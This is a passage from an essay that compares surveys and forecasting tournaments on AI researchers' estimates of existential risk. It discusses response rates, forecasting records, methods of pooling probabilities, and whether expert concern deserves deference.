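### Other surveys

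If the ESPAI results were mainly a product of how AI Impacts works, other teams should get different results. The most prominent survey by another team is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). In the summer of 2024, they invited 99,516 authors who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, and they analysed 4,260 responses.

O'Donovan's team reports a response rate of 7.6% for its survey, while Grace puts that rate at 4%. The higher figure includes every survey that someone started, and the lower one includes only those in the analysis. It is fairer to compare the two teams' surveys by completion rate, which was about 5% of the people O'Donovan's team invited and 14% of those Grace's team reached in 2023. Because its completion rate was lower and it offered no payment, O'Donovan's team has a larger sample but a greater risk of non-response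 bias, and it assumes that there was some self-selection.

One survey asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The survey team did not ask for probabilities because they thought these hide the diversity and uncertainty among scientists. They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

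Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, draws a strong conclusion from this in the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey question can't support that conclusion, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of widespread disinformation may well name disinformation. Grace's respondents did rank false information far above AI systems with badly set goals. The 3.4% also covers only a narrow category. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned human disempowerment. The three categories together make up at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer could fall into several. That is still a small minority, which is good evidence that existential risk isn't most AI researchers' main worry.

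The two surveys are easy to reconcile on the broader outlook. In O'Donovan's survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Most of Grace's respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. These results don't confirm the 5% figure, but they suggest that Grace's respondents weren't unusually pessimistic.

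*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports figures that sound far more alarming than Grace's but aren't comparable with them. A panel of 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. In that study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A severe cyberattack or market crash could cause losses that large without threatening humanity's survival.

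In November 2026 Sandle reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Only 35% of Grace's respondents in 2023 said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. Grace's question didn't ask about policy or offer stopping as an option, so the difference may not reflect a large shift in opinion. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks extinction is. A researcher might want a slower pace because of cyberattacks or unemployment, and another who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% might oppose any delay because of the benefits they expect from AI.

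## Should anyone defer to these opinions?

Even if the survey answers are sincere and representative, and the typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment at about 5%, it is unclear why anyone else should move their own estimate towards that figure. Researchers may know how to build AI without knowing how to forecast its effects, and people with better forecasting records give much lower numbers. Critics add that nobody has the data or models to support any number, and that the experts may be repeating one another.

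### Building AI and forecasting it

Grace and colleagues concede that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and that experts in other fields have often forecast poorly. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a physician reads an MRI scan better than an eight-year-old, but suggests that their judgements about a coming apocalypse might deserve equal weight. This is too strong for AI researchers, who understand the machines that would cause the apocalypse better than most people do. But their knowledge of today's systems becomes less useful as a forecast stretches past a decade and depends on more assumptions.

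The survey's own timelines are the clearest evidence of poor forecasting. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates by which respondents gave even odds of automating every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) should be close together. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. The questions did differ in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and respondents to the question about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific occupations. These differences seem too small to justify a gap of seven decades.

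A smaller change in the question also had a large effect. Half of the respondents were asked by what year HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half were asked how probable it was by a given year. The even-odds date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found evidence that the forecast for tasks had been reported far more widely than the later forecast for occupations, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date.

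The risk answers were steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% however the question was worded. But people can be consistently wrong, and if rewording a question moves a group's forecast for the arrival of HLMI by decades, the group probably doesn't have a precise idea of what would happen afterwards.

Researchers also have little chance to improve. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A forecast of extinction by 2100, for example, can't be checked for decades. A literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones. Grace and Young's counterargument, that no group has shown skill at forecasting speculative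 events more than five years ahead, therefore applies just as much to people who are confident that AI is safe.

### The record so far

Some of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. In 2023 the combined forecast gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could, unaided, build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune (adapt with further training) an open-source language model. AI agents can already do both, so these forecasts were reasonable, if slightly cautious.

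The date by which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, and then jumped to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Progress in the intervening year, which included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, had evidently surprised many respondents.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more systematic test. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other relevant subjects. Participants made forecasts, explained them in writing, and revised them in discussion with a team. They could win money for persuasive explanations and, because nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, for predicting what other participants would say.

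When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

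| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts would have given all four together about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But they weren't independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised all four results, so it would be fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four.

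The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon would be captured from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps experts simply tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

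Across all the questions resolved so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group did better than simple rules that extended the current trend or predicted no change. The institute also found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores don't favour either the more worried or the less worried participants.

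Researchers can underestimate AI's capabilities without underestimating its risks. Faster progress leaves less time to make the technology safe, which is a reason to raise the risk estimate. But most of the survey's risk questions have no deadline, and the outcome question assumes that HLMI exists. A researcher who expected HLMI in 2060 and now expects it in 2030 might still put the chance of disaster at 5%.

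Timing matters more for forecasts with a deadline. When asked to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 more than fourfold, to about 1%. Correcting their timelines would therefore remove some of the difference between them and the AI experts, but probably not all of it.

### Experts who disagree

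The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

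Neither group is an ideal panel. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts may therefore have already been interested in existential risk when they joined. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Several participants later complained of careless answers, and one person the organisers counted as a superforecaster denied being one.

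In a follow-up study, people on both sides looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were closer on a broader set of harms from AI over the next thousand years, which suggests part of their disagreement is about how soon the harm could come.

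Someone who wants to defer to both groups has to combine their numbers, and the result depends on the method. Take 0.4% and 5%, the two ends of Grace and Young's range. Their ordinary average is 2.7%. The geometric mean of the odds is a common alternative. A probability of 0.4% corresponds to odds of 0.004/0.996, or about 0.0040, and 5% corresponds to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0526. Multiplying the odds and taking the square root gives

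√(0.0040 × 0.0526) ≈ 0.0145

which is a probability of about 1.4%, roughly half the ordinary average. The methods differ most when one estimate is very small. If the lower figure were 0.04%, the ordinary average would still be about 2.5%, but the geometric method would give about 0.5%. Adamczewski recommends the geometric method only to people who are willing to take extreme predictions at face value. It also breaks down when anyone answers 0%, as a quarter of respondents did on the outcome question in 2022, because a single zero makes the result zero.

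In this example, the low figure resembles an estimate for extinction alone by 2100, while the 5% also covers disempowerment and usually has no deadline, so neither 2.7% nor 1.4% is an estimate of any particular event. The tournament's 0.38% and 3% are answers to the same question, and combining them gives 1.7% by the ordinary average or 1.1% by the geometric method. Both methods give the two groups equal weight, and the groups' forecasting records so far don't show whether that is justified.

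The superforecasters and the experts agreed more about what to do than about the size of the risk. Asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Asked after the tournament how to divide $50 billion if nobody else were spending anything, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first. Apparently they thought AI risk was neglected, though smaller than the experts thought.

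### Numbers without a model

A week after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of more than 10%, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign". The chance of rain is based on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a hundred years of safety data. There are no comparable data for extinction by AI, because it has never happened. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of this risk "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. In her view, averaging the estimates doesn't help, because none of them has any basis.

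Shendruk is right that the 5% isn't based on frequency data or a tested model, but researchers do have some relevant evidence. They know, for example, that developers don't understand the mechanisms inside the systems they train, which Grace and Young list as a separate argument for concern. Such evidence can make a catastrophe more plausible, but nobody has a method for using it to determine whether the probability is 5% or 0.5%.

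Her point about averaging also needs qualifying, because averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everyone shares. On the tournament's short-range questions, the group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. This is evidence that pooling forecasts can recover information when the forecasters have some, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that they have any about extinction.

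In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway. A government that lets companies develop AI without restrictions is guessing that the risk is small, even if no official writes down a probability. She would rather it used the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to treat the risk as zero until someone can measure it. It doesn't show that AI researchers guess better than other people, and a critic can still say that a government needs more than a guess to justify restricting an industry.

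Grace's other reply is more convincing. People have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and the public could reasonably have taken comfort in that. The surveys would refute that assumption even if every respondent were a terrible forecaster.

### Shared reasons

Readers of the forum LessWrong could vote on whether they found each of Grace and Young's ten arguments compelling. Expert opinion ranked last, which surprised one commenter. The result is less surprising given that many LessWrong readers have followed the debate over AI risk for years and already know the experts' reasons.

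Another commenter replied that AI experts had a terrible record, because five years earlier one could have made a compelling case that they were close to a consensus against AI risk. The commenter concluded that current expert opinion couldn't be much more reliable unless something had made experts wiser. Such a consensus would be a serious problem for the argument, but the surveys don't show one. In 2016 the median researcher already gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance, the same as in 2022 and 2023. Even the 2% median in the separate 2019 survey doesn't show a consensus that the risk is negligible.

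The commenter may have been thinking of what researchers said in public. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls that before 2012 they knew the arguments for concern but assumed others in the field had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, the researcher concluded that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical, and pointed to earlier cycles of hype that came to nothing. Researchers' silence was a poor guide to their opinions, so the apparent consensus would have misled anyone who deferred to it.

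The number of respondents can also mislead. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, and everyone's errors are equally large on average, then the mean of n answers is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. For the 2,778 respondents in 2023, a correlation of 0.2 would reduce the sample to the equivalent of five independent people. A correlation of 0.05 would reduce it to about twenty. Nobody knows the real value, but a large survey of people who have read the same books and heard the same talks may contain much less information than its size suggests.

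The tournament participants' estimates show signs of shared influences. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so their differences may partly reflect a general outlook rather than knowledge of AI. One reader of the tournament report noticed that the background material listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were 5%. A participant who had put the risk at 22% suspected that others treated the published estimates of about 10% as the highest they could respectably give.

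Agreement can still be evidence when everyone relies on the same reasons. When twenty mathematicians check a proof, they all read the same argument, but their agreement counts for more than the author's word because any of them could have found a mistake. So the value of the researchers' agreement depends on how carefully they have examined the case for concern. Many respondents had hardly thought about it, which makes them more independent of the AI safety community but less useful as checkers.

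### Concern as a reason to investigate

A reader can treat the experts' concern as a reason to investigate the risk without adopting their estimate of it. Their concern can justify this even if they can't tell a 5% risk from a 0.5% one, as long as they can recognise that a serious question about their own field is still open. Grace takes a similar view in the FAQ, describing the survey figures as rough estimates that often warrant urgent further analysis more than action on the exact numbers.

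In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes doing this. He had worried more about climate change than about AI. In 2026 another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, announced immediately after winning a Fields Medal that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman later invited Gowers to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers was neither an expert nor as concerned as Tsimerman, but he accepted because the stakes were high and he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He also decided to study the arguments properly.

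Gowers had put off looking into the risk, partly for fear that it would leave him with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. Once he began reading, he found that his reasons for dismissing the risk were what he calls "layer-1" arguments, the ones that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. Those replies have replies of their own, and he is "far too uncertain" to try to persuade readers of any particular position. Other people's concern got him to examine the question, and after that he relied on the arguments.

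Few people have time for this, but a legislature can commission the same kind of study. The main danger is a one-sided reading list. Gowers organised much of his post around a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. A mathematician who had turned to AI safety gave him the copy. Anyone following his example should also read the explanations given by the tournament's superforecasters, who heard the case for concern over four months and mostly still put the risk of extinction below 1%.
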